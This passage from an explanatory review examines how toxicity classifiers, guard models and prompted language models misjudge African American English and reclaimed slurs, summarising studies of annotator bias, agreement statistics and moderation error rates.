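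Sap and colleagues also applied both classifiers to ordinary tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' dataset. The first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. On another 5.4 million tweets, by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. From these averages, Sap and colleagues reported that tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive.

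Perspective's scores also correlated with AAE, at 0.31 in Davidson's tweets and 0.45 in Founta's. In random samples of the ordinary tweets, the correlation was about 0.05, partly because AAE tweets and high scores are both rarer there. Figures from collections built with hate terms are not a reliable measure of how often a filter makes mistakes across a whole platform.

Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022) reported the same pattern in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*. Annotators had disproportionately labelled AAE tweets as hateful and offensive, and newer BERT-based classifiers reproduced the difference.

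### Five collections and a comparison by keyword

Davidson and colleagues trained a simpler classifier, which counts words and short phrases, on each of five collections. Two were the 2017 and 2018 tweets. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had labelled the third themselves, Waseem had given the fourth to feminist and anti-racist activists to label, and the fifth came from Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues. They applied the classifiers to tweets by users whose writing averaged at least 80% on one of the detector's vocabularies.

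| Training tweets | Labelled by | Classed as | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's | researchers | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem's | activists | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson's | crowdworkers | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson's | crowdworkers | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Golbeck's | researchers | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
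| Founta's | crowdworkers | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta's | crowdworkers | hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

The only clear gap in the other direction was for racism in Waseem and Hovy's collection, where the classifier labelled well under 1% of either group's tweets as racist. Activists' labels led to as large a gap as other people's, so expertise in racism and sexism did not prevent the problem.

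The gaps might only reflect differences in how often each group uses certain words. The n-word with a final "-a" appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the b-word appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words.

Most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. Among tweets containing the n-word, the classifier trained on Davidson's tweets labelled 57.8% of the Black-aligned ones as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. One would hope for a lower rate for Black-aligned tweets, but the classifier labelled nearly all the rest offensive, so over 99% of each group's tweets were labelled either hate speech or offensive. The classifier trained on Founta's tweets did the same. Among tweets containing the b-word, it was also 2.7 times as likely to label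 a tweet as hate speech if the author was Black-aligned (7.4% compared with 2.7%), though it labelled almost all the others abusive.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the disparities tend to persist, and in several categories they do. For the two crowdworker collections, though, the more important result is that the word alone was nearly always enough to get a tweet flagged, whoever wrote it. Such a rule treats both groups' uses of the word identically but still flags far more Black-aligned tweets, because the word is fifteen times as common in them.

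These two words cannot account for most of the overall gap. They appear in at most 4% of Black-aligned tweets, but the classifier trained on Davidson's tweets labelled 22% of all Black-aligned tweets offensive or hateful. The rest of the gap must come from other swear words or from harmless features of the dialect.

### Swear words and grammar

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of grammar and word choice. They trained one BERT classifier on Davidson's tweets and another on Founta's, then applied both to 50,000 tweets that the dialect detector rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. The classifier trained on Davidson's tweets labelled 28.5% of them offensive.

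They then had a program replace the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, for example changing "knew about her ass" to "knew about her butt".

| Category | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson's tweets) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (Davidson's tweets) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta's tweets) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate speech (Founta's tweets) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

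Swear words matter a great deal, but 64.1% is still more than twice the rate for the full set of AAE tweets. That difference is partly due to the method. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 of the reworded tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and broadly confirmed the result, but the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

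Grammar seemed to make hardly any difference. Harris and colleagues searched the 50,000 tweets for phrases typical of four kinds of AAE grammar, such as "they be" and "can't nobody". The first classifier labelled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each group offensive, about the same share as in the whole set.

This comparison is limited because the detector had classified all the tweets as AAE, so the result shows only that tweets with these phrases fared no worse than other AAE tweets. The phrase list also missed most AAE grammar, and only 138 tweets matched the category that includes double negatives. To measure how the grammar itself affects a score, researchers would have to translate the same tweets into standard English while keeping the swearing unchanged, which Harris and colleagues leave to future work.

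### What annotators know about the author

If the labels are at fault, they should change when annotators learn more about the tweet. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets from Davidson's and Founta's collections. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to say whether each tweet was offensive to them and could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw the detector's guess at its dialect, and a third saw the tweet with its author's likely race. Five workers from each group rated every tweet.

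When workers saw only the text, the AAE tweets averaged 0.55 for "offensive to anyone", with "yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Giving workers either the dialect or the race as well, which the researchers call priming, lowered the average to 0.44. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race. For "offensive to you", only the race significantly lowered the average, from 0.33 to 0.25.

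Since the tweets were the same in all three conditions, this is good evidence that the labels depend on something other than the text. It is less clear what changed the workers' minds. The instructions in the primed conditions also said that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE, and at least the version about race came with examples that marked such tweets as not toxic. Workers may simply have done as they were told. Some may also have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. (Whether platforms should act on such information is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

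### Who the annotators are

About three-quarters of the workers in that experiment were white. Two later studies suggest that recruiting more Black annotators would, by itself, change the labels less than one might expect.

For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) first asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, five of them in AAE without swearing. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist (a correlation of 0.09) and much less likely to call anti-Black posts racist (−0.57).

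In the second part, 173 people rated 571 posts, and this time the AAE posts could contain swearing and slurs. Conservative raters found the AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The difference was larger for posts containing the n-word with a final "-a". This fits the evidence that annotators object mainly to particular words and disagree more about those words than about AAE without them.

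Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores for the AAE posts with the racism ratings from different groups of raters. The scores matched the ratings more closely when the raters believed there is one correct English. They also matched white raters' ratings slightly better than Black raters', though that difference could be chance (p = 0.07). The team calls this part of the study a pilot.

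Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three groups of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and neither. The raters judged 25,500 news comments, and each comment received five ratings from each group. The researchers chose two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people. The odds that the third group called a comment toxic were 0.986 times those of the African American group, a difference that could be due to chance. African American raters were more likely to see identity attacks and threats, and less likely to see insults.

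Two groups can give similar ratings on average and still disagree about individual comments. On about 12% of comments, the average ratings of the African American group and the third group were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the two groups' averages were equal. The disagreements went both ways and largely cancelled out in the overall averages.

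Goyal and colleagues did not select comments in AAE, so their result applies to comments about groups, not to dialect. They also hired only people who scored at least 75% on 50 screening questions with set answers, which may have removed some of the people most likely to disagree. An annotator can also be African American without speaking AAE or approving of every use of it. Telling annotators about the dialect and its conventions has changed labels for AAE more reliably than choosing annotators by race.

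### If AAE tweets were more toxic on average

Sap and colleagues applied their classifiers to millions of ordinary, unlabelled tweets. They assumed, as they state in a footnote, that the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect. If AAE tweets were toxic more often, some of the extra flags would be correct. Davidson and colleagues face the same difficulty in their main comparison.

The classifier trained on Founta's tweets labelled 17.8% of Black-aligned and 8.0% of white-aligned tweets abusive. Suppose 3% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.1% of white-aligned ones really are abusive, the extremes of Founta's estimate. Even if the classifier caught every abusive tweet, it would still wrongly flag about 15% of the harmless Black-aligned tweets and 8% of the harmless white-aligned ones. The two false positive rates would be equal only if more than a tenth of Black-aligned tweets were abusive.

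Founta's estimate is for Twitter as a whole, so it doesn't rule out such a rate for one group, but it makes that rate hard to believe. The argument is weaker for Davidson's "offensive" category, which covers casual swearing. Swear words may well be more common in AAE tweets, and if they are, more of those tweets would be "offensive" in this sense.

The dispute over whether annotators mislabel dialect as toxic is less about facts than about what the label should mean. The labels are right by definition if a text is offensive whenever a typical crowdworker says so, but many are wrong if the standard is how the intended readers react. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one likely to make someone leave a discussion. This favours using the intended readers' reaction for a conversation among AAE speakers, but doesn't settle which standard to use for a mixed audience.

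Some of the evidence does not depend on the assumption. In the priming experiment, people gave different ratings to the same tweets. Spears's sentence pairs and Harris and colleagues' reworded tweets compare texts that are supposed to mean the same thing. The 46.3% and 9.0% figures don't depend on the assumption either, because they come from labelled tweets, but they do depend on the labels being right. If annotators called harmless AAE tweets offensive, the real rate of wrongful flags would be higher than 46.3%.

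*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) tested six tools, including Perspective, on tweets, YouTube text and two sets of spoken interviews. It compared texts with similar content by adjusting for grammar, types of words and meaning, and most of the tools still showed a bias against AAE expressions. A difference in topic is therefore less likely to explain the earlier results.

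### What errors in the dialect detector do to the estimates

The dialect detector's mistakes can make the measured gap too small or too large. Suppose a filter flags 40% of AAE tweets and 10% of others, a gap of 30 points. If 20% of the tweets the detector labels AAE are not AAE, and 5% of those it labels white-aligned are AAE, the measured rates are 34% and 11.5%, a gap of 22.5 points. Mistakes unrelated to how offensive a tweet seems always shrink the gap in this way.

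Other mistakes by the dialect detector can exaggerate the measured bias. Davidson and colleagues point out that the detector may rely on some of the same words that lead the classifiers to flag a tweet. It may then count a white author's tweet as AAE because it contains the n-word, and miss a Black author's tweet about the weather. The AAE group would be left with the tweets most likely to be flagged.

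Nobody has measured how these two errors balance out. The tweets by people who stated their race offer a partial check, because that comparison does not use the detector. The gap was smaller there, with a ratio of 1.5 instead of about 2.1 for the same classifier. The detector may have exaggerated the gap, but many African Americans write most of their tweets in standard English, which would also lower the ratio. In that survey, the detector's AAE estimate correlated at only 0.21 with being African American, so the two comparisons cover rather different sets of tweets.

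Sap and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues, Harris and colleagues, and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), which tests repairs for the bias, all used the same detector. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than four independent measurements would be. A collection of tweets by known AAE speakers, labelled by other AAE speakers, would avoid the problem. In 2022, Harris and colleagues identified the lack of such a collection as a gap in the field.

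## Reclaimed slurs: when the same words insult or express solidarity

Many Black speakers use the n-word with a final "-a" for themselves and each other, and it is one of the words that get posts in AAE flagged. Some gay and transgender people have similarly reclaimed "queer" and the f-word, and some women have reclaimed the b-word. All four words also appear in attacks on these groups. Philosophers of language have tried to explain how one word can both insult and express solidarity, and their answers help show how much a filter could learn from the text of a post.

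### How a slur comes to express solidarity

*Call me by my name* (Bianchi, 2024) explains that a slur insults people for belonging to a group, so it also insults members who are not in the conversation. A word like "idiot" insults only one person, usually for something that person did. Yet members of a group may use a slur for that group among themselves to show friendship or pride. *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) compares two accounts of how they do this.

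Claudia Bianchi (2014) argues that a reclaimed slur keeps its insulting meaning. On her "echoic" account, the speaker repeats the slur as other people's word and makes clear that he rejects the contempt behind it. In her example, two gay friends are discussing a new colleague, Tom, and one uses the f-slur to say he is sure that Tom is gay. He means the claim about Tom sincerely but is mocking the idea that gay people deserve contempt. Like other irony, this works only if the listener recognises the speaker's attitude. Tone of voice, facial expression and knowing that the speaker is gay all help.

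This would explain why such uses are mostly limited to in-group speakers. A straight colleague might reject the contempt just as firmly, but anyone who overheard him could not be sure. Exceptions are possible when an outsider's attitude is clear enough. Bianchi thinks this happened with "queer", which gay and transgender people allowed academics to use.

Robin Jeshion argues in *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020) that a reclaimed slur gains a second meaning in one of two ways. In pride reclamation, members of the group openly call themselves by the slur and present it as a suitable name for the group. "Queer" and "Black" were reclaimed this way, and outsiders now use both. In insular reclamation, people who face the same oppression use the word to express camaraderie with each other, and they do not offer it to anyone else. Jeshion's examples are the n-word and the b-word. On this view, a white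 speaker who uses the n-word in a friendly way fails to express that camaraderie, even if everyone present knows he means well, because he does not share the experience that the word refers to.

Jeshion argues that the echoic account cannot explain how a slur ever becomes neutral, because irony leaves its insulting meaning intact. Jusińska thinks that Jeshion neglects how confrontational the early uses were. The activists who handed out flyers titled "Queers Read This" at New York's 1990 Pride parade wanted people to hear the insult and see it defied. Jusińska therefore combines the accounts, proposing that speakers first echo the slur, then identify with the echo, and that others imitate them until a new meaning takes hold. Outsiders may adopt that meaning, change it, or recognise it without using it. The process can also stall or divide the group. Many Black people, for example, oppose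 any use of the n-word.

Both accounts pose a problem for a filter that processes only text. If Bianchi is right, the difference between an insult and a joke depends largely on context that a short post leaves out. If Jeshion is right, the filter must choose between two meanings, as it would with "bank", but the surrounding words often fit both. "Look at these f-words", posted under a photograph of two men, could come from a friend or from a stranger who despises them. A classifier that receives only the caption must give both posts the same score.

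The author's identity should matter less for words like "queer", which many people now use neutrally. Even with the n-word, the text may contain clues that the author belongs to the group, such as the "-a" spelling or a phrase like "some of us". But outsiders can copy these clues, and group members can use a reclaimed word to insult each other.

### Drag queens' tweets and queer slang

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) compared Perspective's scores for different people's tweets. According to *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), Perspective rated tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, a televised drag competition, as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. Dorn and colleagues also note that many transgender and non-binary communities use mock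 rudeness to build solidarity and prepare each other for discrimination, though their own tests cover only slurs.

The comparison with white nationalists is striking, but the scores alone do not give an error rate, because white nationalists can be polite and some of the drag queens' tweets may be rude by Perspective's definition. The scores also do not show that any platform removed a tweet.

Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, come closer to measuring an error rate. They collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang from film and television subtitles, Reddit posts and podcast transcripts. The sentences use more than 500 terms, most of which are not slurs. The researchers then ran two classifiers on the sentences with a threshold of 0.5. The first, which the makers of the Dolma collection use to filter training text for language models, flagged 7.81%. The second, a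 version of HateBERT trained to detect implicit hate, flagged 31.16%. Because annotators had judged every sentence harmless, these are false positive rates.

Sentences with reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but some other slang scored as high, including "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family". Both phrases come from drag slang, much of which originated in Black and Latino communities, so the same phrase can count as queer slang and as AAE. An adjective formed from the c-word also scored high. It is high praise in drag slang, but Veloso and colleagues suspect the classifiers were responding to its older, misogynistic sense.

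The two rates depend on one person's judgement more than one would expect from the size of the collection. The lead researcher labelled most of the sentences alone, though 33 volunteers checked about 12% of the collection and mostly agreed with her about harm. The team also left 121 doubtful sentences by apparent in-group authors out of the public version, so the rates exclude some of the hardest cases. Measuring how much the slang itself adds to the rates would require a comparison with other harmless sentences from the same subtitles, posts and podcasts.

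### Telling a model who wrote the post

Dorn and colleagues directly tested whether the author's identity changes how a tweet is judged. They began with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. From these they picked tweets that used a slur apparently without contempt but that Detoxify scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slur with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled each blank with eight words in turn, including "queer", "sissy" and the f-word.

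Six transgender or non-binary annotators, recruited through Queer in AI, rated the texts for harm, with two annotators per text. Each annotator rated each assigned text twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur names and once assuming that the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author was in the group and 82.4% harmful if the author was not.

On these figures, about two-thirds of the texts changed from harmless to harmful when only the supposed author changed. A filter without information about the author must misjudge one of the two versions. But the instructions produced part of this gap. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm, including "uses a slur in a pejorative way", applied only to outsiders, so an annotator who followed them closely would have labeled many in-group insults harmless.

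The annotators still found some in-group uses harmful, mostly when the author applied the slur to someone else. They never judged it harmful when an in-group author recalled being called the slur. When the author was outside the group, they were more lenient towards quotations, counter-speech and discussions of the slur.

The team tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. Given only the post and the definition of harm, the language models were too strict with in-group authors and too lenient with outsiders. GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the texts that were harmful from an in-group author, but only 18% of its flags were correct, compared with 19% for Llama 2 and 24% for Mistral. When the author was an outsider, the three models missed between 36% and 68% of the harmful texts.

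The models' scores also depended heavily on which slur filled the blank. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores when the model had no information about the author, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. The models relied less on the word when they were given information about the author.

The clearest test uses the 464 texts whose wording showed that the author was in-group, for example by calling the group "us". The paper gives precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful texts flagged). Every recall figure is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which implies that 15 of these texts were harmful. The false positive rates below are approximations based on that count.

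| Model | Post alone | Told that the author is in-group | Told, with four worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 35% | 15–23% |
| Llama 2 | 46% | 46% | 15% |
| Mistral | 27% | 11% | 5% |
| Detoxify | 45% | not tested | not tested |
| Perspective | 19% | not tested | not tested |

(GPT-3.5 has a range in the last column because its published figures are inconsistent with each other.)

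Each worked example contained a post, a statement about its author, a harm score and the reasoning behind the score. In one, a transgender author describes a customer who refused to pay for coffee because of who was serving it. The reasoning behind its score is that recalling an insult does no harm.

Dorn and colleagues stress how badly the models still did on these texts. F1, a summary measure that combines precision and recall, never rose above 0.24. But precision is bound to be low when 97% of the texts are harmless, just as most flags are wrong on a platform where toxic posts are rare. Telling the models about the author reduced wrongful flags for two of the three, and the worked examples reduced them for all three. The help also made the models miss more harmful texts. Mistral caught 11 of the 15 without the information about the author and 5 with both kinds of help, though 15 texts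 are too few to measure this effect well.

The paper's discussion also says telling models that an author belonged to the in-group lowered their F1 by 19.8% on average, but its results table does not support this. When models were given the author's identity but no examples, F1 rose for GPT-3.5 and hardly changed for the other two.

These rates don't apply to ordinary posts, because the researchers chose tweets that Detoxify had already scored as toxic. That selection makes Detoxify in particular look worse than it would on a random sample. The language models are also several generations old, and the next section covers newer ones. The experiment does show that these models could use a statement about the author, and that they used it better when someone explained why it mattered.

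### Disagreement inside the communities

Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed on the ratings of 83% of the texts when they assumed the author belonged to the group. This suggests that a filter could use the community's own standard. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and found much less agreement.

The researchers chose 300 posts, 100 each for the f-word, the n-word and the b-word, from new posts on X and older research collections. Members of the group concerned then answered seven questions about each post, including whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and what kind of reclamation was present, using Jeshion's two categories. Annotators also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author did not. The researchers received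 21 completed sets of annotations (six for the f-word, six for the n-word and nine for the b-word) and interviewed seven of the annotators.

To measure agreement they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is how often two annotators disagree about the same post, and D_e is how often they would disagree if the same answers were assigned at random. Suppose half of all answers are "yes", so two random answers differ 50% of the time. If annotators disagree on 40% of posts, alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when annotators disagree more often than chance would predict. Researchers usually want an alpha of about 0.8 before they treat labels as reliable.

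| Question | f-word | n-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation is it? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Overall figure | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The overall figures appear to be averages over all seven questions, including an optional one about secondary context that had almost no agreement. The rows about reporting are therefore more relevant to a filter.

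Annotators can agree on most posts even when alpha is low. For the n-word with an in-group author, about 24% of the answers were "report", so two annotators answering at random at that rate would differ on 37% of posts. An alpha of 0.17 means that they differed on about 30%. When the author was an outsider, they differed on about 53%, slightly more than chance.

Annotators still wanted to report fewer posts when the author was in-group. They wanted to report 24% of the n-word posts from an in-group author and 54% from an outsider. The figures were 29% and 56% for the f-word, and 41% and 56% for the b-word. These gaps are much smaller than the one in Dorn and colleagues' data. A rule that allowed every in-group use and reported every outsider's would often go against what these annotators wanted.

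Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post said that b-words "want a lemonade moment so bad". Annotators labelled its context differently because one took it to be about Beyoncé, whose album is called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements came from people's relationship to the word. A transgender interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men, although people also use it against transgender people. Interviewees who knew the b-word from other countries described it as more openly hostile to women there than in the United States.

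This is a serious problem for the idea of a single in-group "correct answer". Filters usually learn from a majority vote, and a vote among a few annotators is unstable when opinion is divided. If 40% of a community would report a post, six members chosen at random would produce a majority for reporting it about 18% of the time and a tie about 28% of the time. A different six could reverse the label even if no one made a mistake. Tests have the same weakness, since a model that exactly reproduced one annotator's answers would be marked wrong on about 30% of the in-group n-word posts when tested against another's.

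Twenty-one annotators are too few to show how divided these communities are, and Chance and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, so their annotators probably knew far more about AI than most people do. The annotators received no training, some were not native English speakers, and nearly 12% of the required answers for the b-word are missing, so part of the measured disagreement may be confusion about the questions. The study also had no comparison group of outsiders, so it cannot show whether in-group annotators are better than others at recognising a reclaimed slur.

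The difference from Dorn and colleagues' 83% is probably due largely to method. Their annotators worked from a detailed definition that exempted most in-group speech, which they could have applied consistently without agreeing with it. The texts came from tweets that already looked harmless. Before testing the models, the team also dropped 88 texts that one annotator had labeled harmful and the other harmless. Chance and colleagues instead asked people what they personally wanted a filter to do.

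Perspective's scores do not match even the divided opinions that Chance and colleagues recorded. The researchers compared its score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report each post. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when the author was in-group and 0.14 when the author was an outsider, so Perspective in effect scored these posts as though outsiders had written them. It gave every n-word post a score of at least 0.40. For the f-word, the difference was nearly the same for in-group authors (0.31) and outsiders (0.30). For the b-word, Perspective was slightly closer to the judgements of posts by in-group authors (0.18) than to those of posts by outsiders (0.22).

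Some of the largest differences were unrelated to divided opinion. One post was about smoking twenty "f-words" at once, using the word as British slang for cigarettes. Perspective scored it 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it. A filter could learn to avoid that mistake from the text alone. The n-word posts with large gaps included an exclamation that somebody had "DOUBLED DOWN", where annotators' answers depended on who they thought was speaking.

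## Guard models and language models as moderators

Perspective learned what counts as toxic from its training labels, and forum operators who disagreed could change only the threshold. Many of the systems now replacing it are language models that receive a written rule together with the post. An operator could, in principle, add to the rule that members of the forum call themselves "queer". Whether that helps depends on the kind of model and on what it learned in training.

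### From a written rule to a verdict

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Guard models use this calculation to reach a verdict. ShieldGemma, which Google built on its general-purpose model Gemma 2, receives a message, a rule (for example, one against hate speech) and the question of whether the message breaks the rule. It computes a raw score z for each of two possible next words, "Yes" and "No", and the two scores give a probability:

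$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

With raw scores of 3 for "Yes" and 2 for "No", the probability of a violation is 0.73. This is above the 0.5 threshold that Chance and Chang used in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of moderation systems, so it counts as a violation.

Google trained ShieldGemma on examples of this task, so it can learn the same kind of association as Perspective. If nearly every training example with a certain slur broke the rules, the slur may push the model towards "Yes" regardless of the rule it is given.

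Other systems differ in what they take in and what they return.

| System | Input | Output | Can the operator change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (Google) | a message and a written rule | probability that the message breaks the rule | yes |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | a message and a list of 14 hazard categories | "safe" or "unsafe", with the category | in principle, by editing the list |
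| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | a user's request and a chatbot's answer | whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal | no |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | text or an image | a score for each category of harm | no, only the thresholds |
| Prompted moderator | a text and any instructions | whatever the instructions ask for | yes |

Chance and Chang class Llama Guard 3 with WildGuard as a system that a prompt cannot steer, but they ran it only with its standard categories. An operator can edit those categories because they are part of the prompt, though a model trained on one list may not follow another reliably.

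The standard rules are unclear about reclaimed slurs. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Chance and Chang argue that a friendly in-group use does neither, so a model that followed the definition would allow it. ShieldGemma's hate speech rule explicitly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, and a reclaimed slur can fit both descriptions.

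### Harmless and harmful texts in the same test

In principle, a general-purpose model with a good prompt could serve as a guard model. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven public collections. The texts include questions that only sound dangerous, descriptions of immoral acts, and statements about social groups. Each general-purpose model had to choose option A to flag a text or option B to leave it unflagged.

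| Model | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

(The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

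Two forums with the same policy could get opposite results if they used different models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged most of the texts it was given, including a harmless post in which someone disclosed something about themselves. OLMo passed a statement that excluded a group without using a slur. The four guard models tested flagged fewer harmless texts than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harm, especially kinds that their own rules do not cover.

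Llama's 84.8% false positive rate should be read with some caution. "Flag" was always option A, so a model that tends to pick the first option would look like a very strict moderator. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same model that DeepSeek retrained to reason before answering, had a false positive rate of 16.5%. Llama's high rate therefore reflects how it answers multiple-choice questions as much as what it judges harmful.

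Hu also compared each model's confidence with how often it was right. All six of the main general-purpose models were overconfident. One standard correction divides the difference between the two raw scores by a constant T, called the temperature:

$$P(\text{flag}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{flag}} - z_{\text{pass}})/T}}$$

If the difference is 4, the probability is 0.98 with T = 1 and 0.79 with T = 3. Choosing the best T for each model cut the calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, to between about a third and a sixth of what it was. This helps sites that send doubtful cases to human moderators. But it changes no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, because a positive difference stays positive. If a group's harmless posts scored above 0.5 before the correction, they would still be flagged.

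None of the seven collections tests dialect, and Hu's main results do not compare groups. The texts are also harder to classify than most posts on a real site, so the rates can help compare models but not predict how many users a model would wrongly flag.

### Eight systems and 300 posts with slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test of written rules, and Chance and Chang's audit is the most detailed such test so far. They tested the four moderation systems in the table above and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a small Llama-based model they call WildChat), using Perspective as a baseline.

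Chance and Chang used the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had shown to community members. The members had judged what kind of reclamation, if any, each post contained, assuming its author was in-group. Chance and Chang counted a post as "reclaimed" if most annotators saw either kind of reclamation and as "derogatory" if most saw neither. They measured agreement between a system and these labels with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

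Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. They were highest for the b-word. For the n-word, all were negative except Llama 3.1's, which was only 0.04. Being built for moderation made no consistent difference. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 were nearly tied, and WildGuard did worst of all the systems. Perspective was also near the bottom.

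These are poor results, but the labels account for some of them. The annotators had barely agreed with each other on the question behind the labels. Their alpha was 0.05 for the n-word, 0.07 for the f-word and 0.18 for the b-word. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average answers of one panel of k annotators would correlate with those of a second panel of the same size:

$$r_k = \frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

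This gives roughly 0.24 for the n-word and 0.31 for the f-word, with six annotators each, and 0.66 for the b-word, with nine. The estimates are rough because merging the two kinds of reclamation may have raised agreement. No system can closely match labels that a second panel would not reproduce. The three slurs rank in the same order in the systems' results. Chance and Chang take the poor results on the n-word as a sign that current systems serve Black users worst. That may be true, but less reliable labels would produce the same pattern.

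The systems' task also differed from the annotators'. The annotators assumed an in-group author, whereas the basic prompt for the general-purpose models did not mention the author. The guard models do not classify reclamation, so Chance and Chang had to convert their outputs. They counted "unsafe" from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", and did the same when WildGuard labelled a post a harmful request. But a post on X is not a request, and WildGuard is designed for conversations with chatbots.

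### What WildGuard, Llama Guard and OpenAI's scores show

Some of the findings don't depend on the disputed labels. WildGuard flagged every post labelled reclaimed. Its accuracy was 0.37 and about 41% of the posts were derogatory, so it must have flagged about nine in ten of the derogatory posts and about 96% of all the posts. A platform that used it to moderate these words would in practice get much the same result as from a keyword list. The annotators wanted to report only just over half of the posts even if an outsider had written them, so WildGuard was much too strict by the community's standard whoever wrote the posts.

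Llama Guard 3 outputs a category, which was nearly always hate. It gave similar categories to posts that used slurs in reclaimed and derogatory ways, and it flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates. The published definition of hate seems to have had little influence on these classifications.

OpenAI's endpoint wrongly gave many reclaimed uses raised scores for hate and harassment, and it scored many derogatory posts with the b-word close to zero for hate. Two of Wang and Song's four newer models were similarly lenient towards hateful statements about women.

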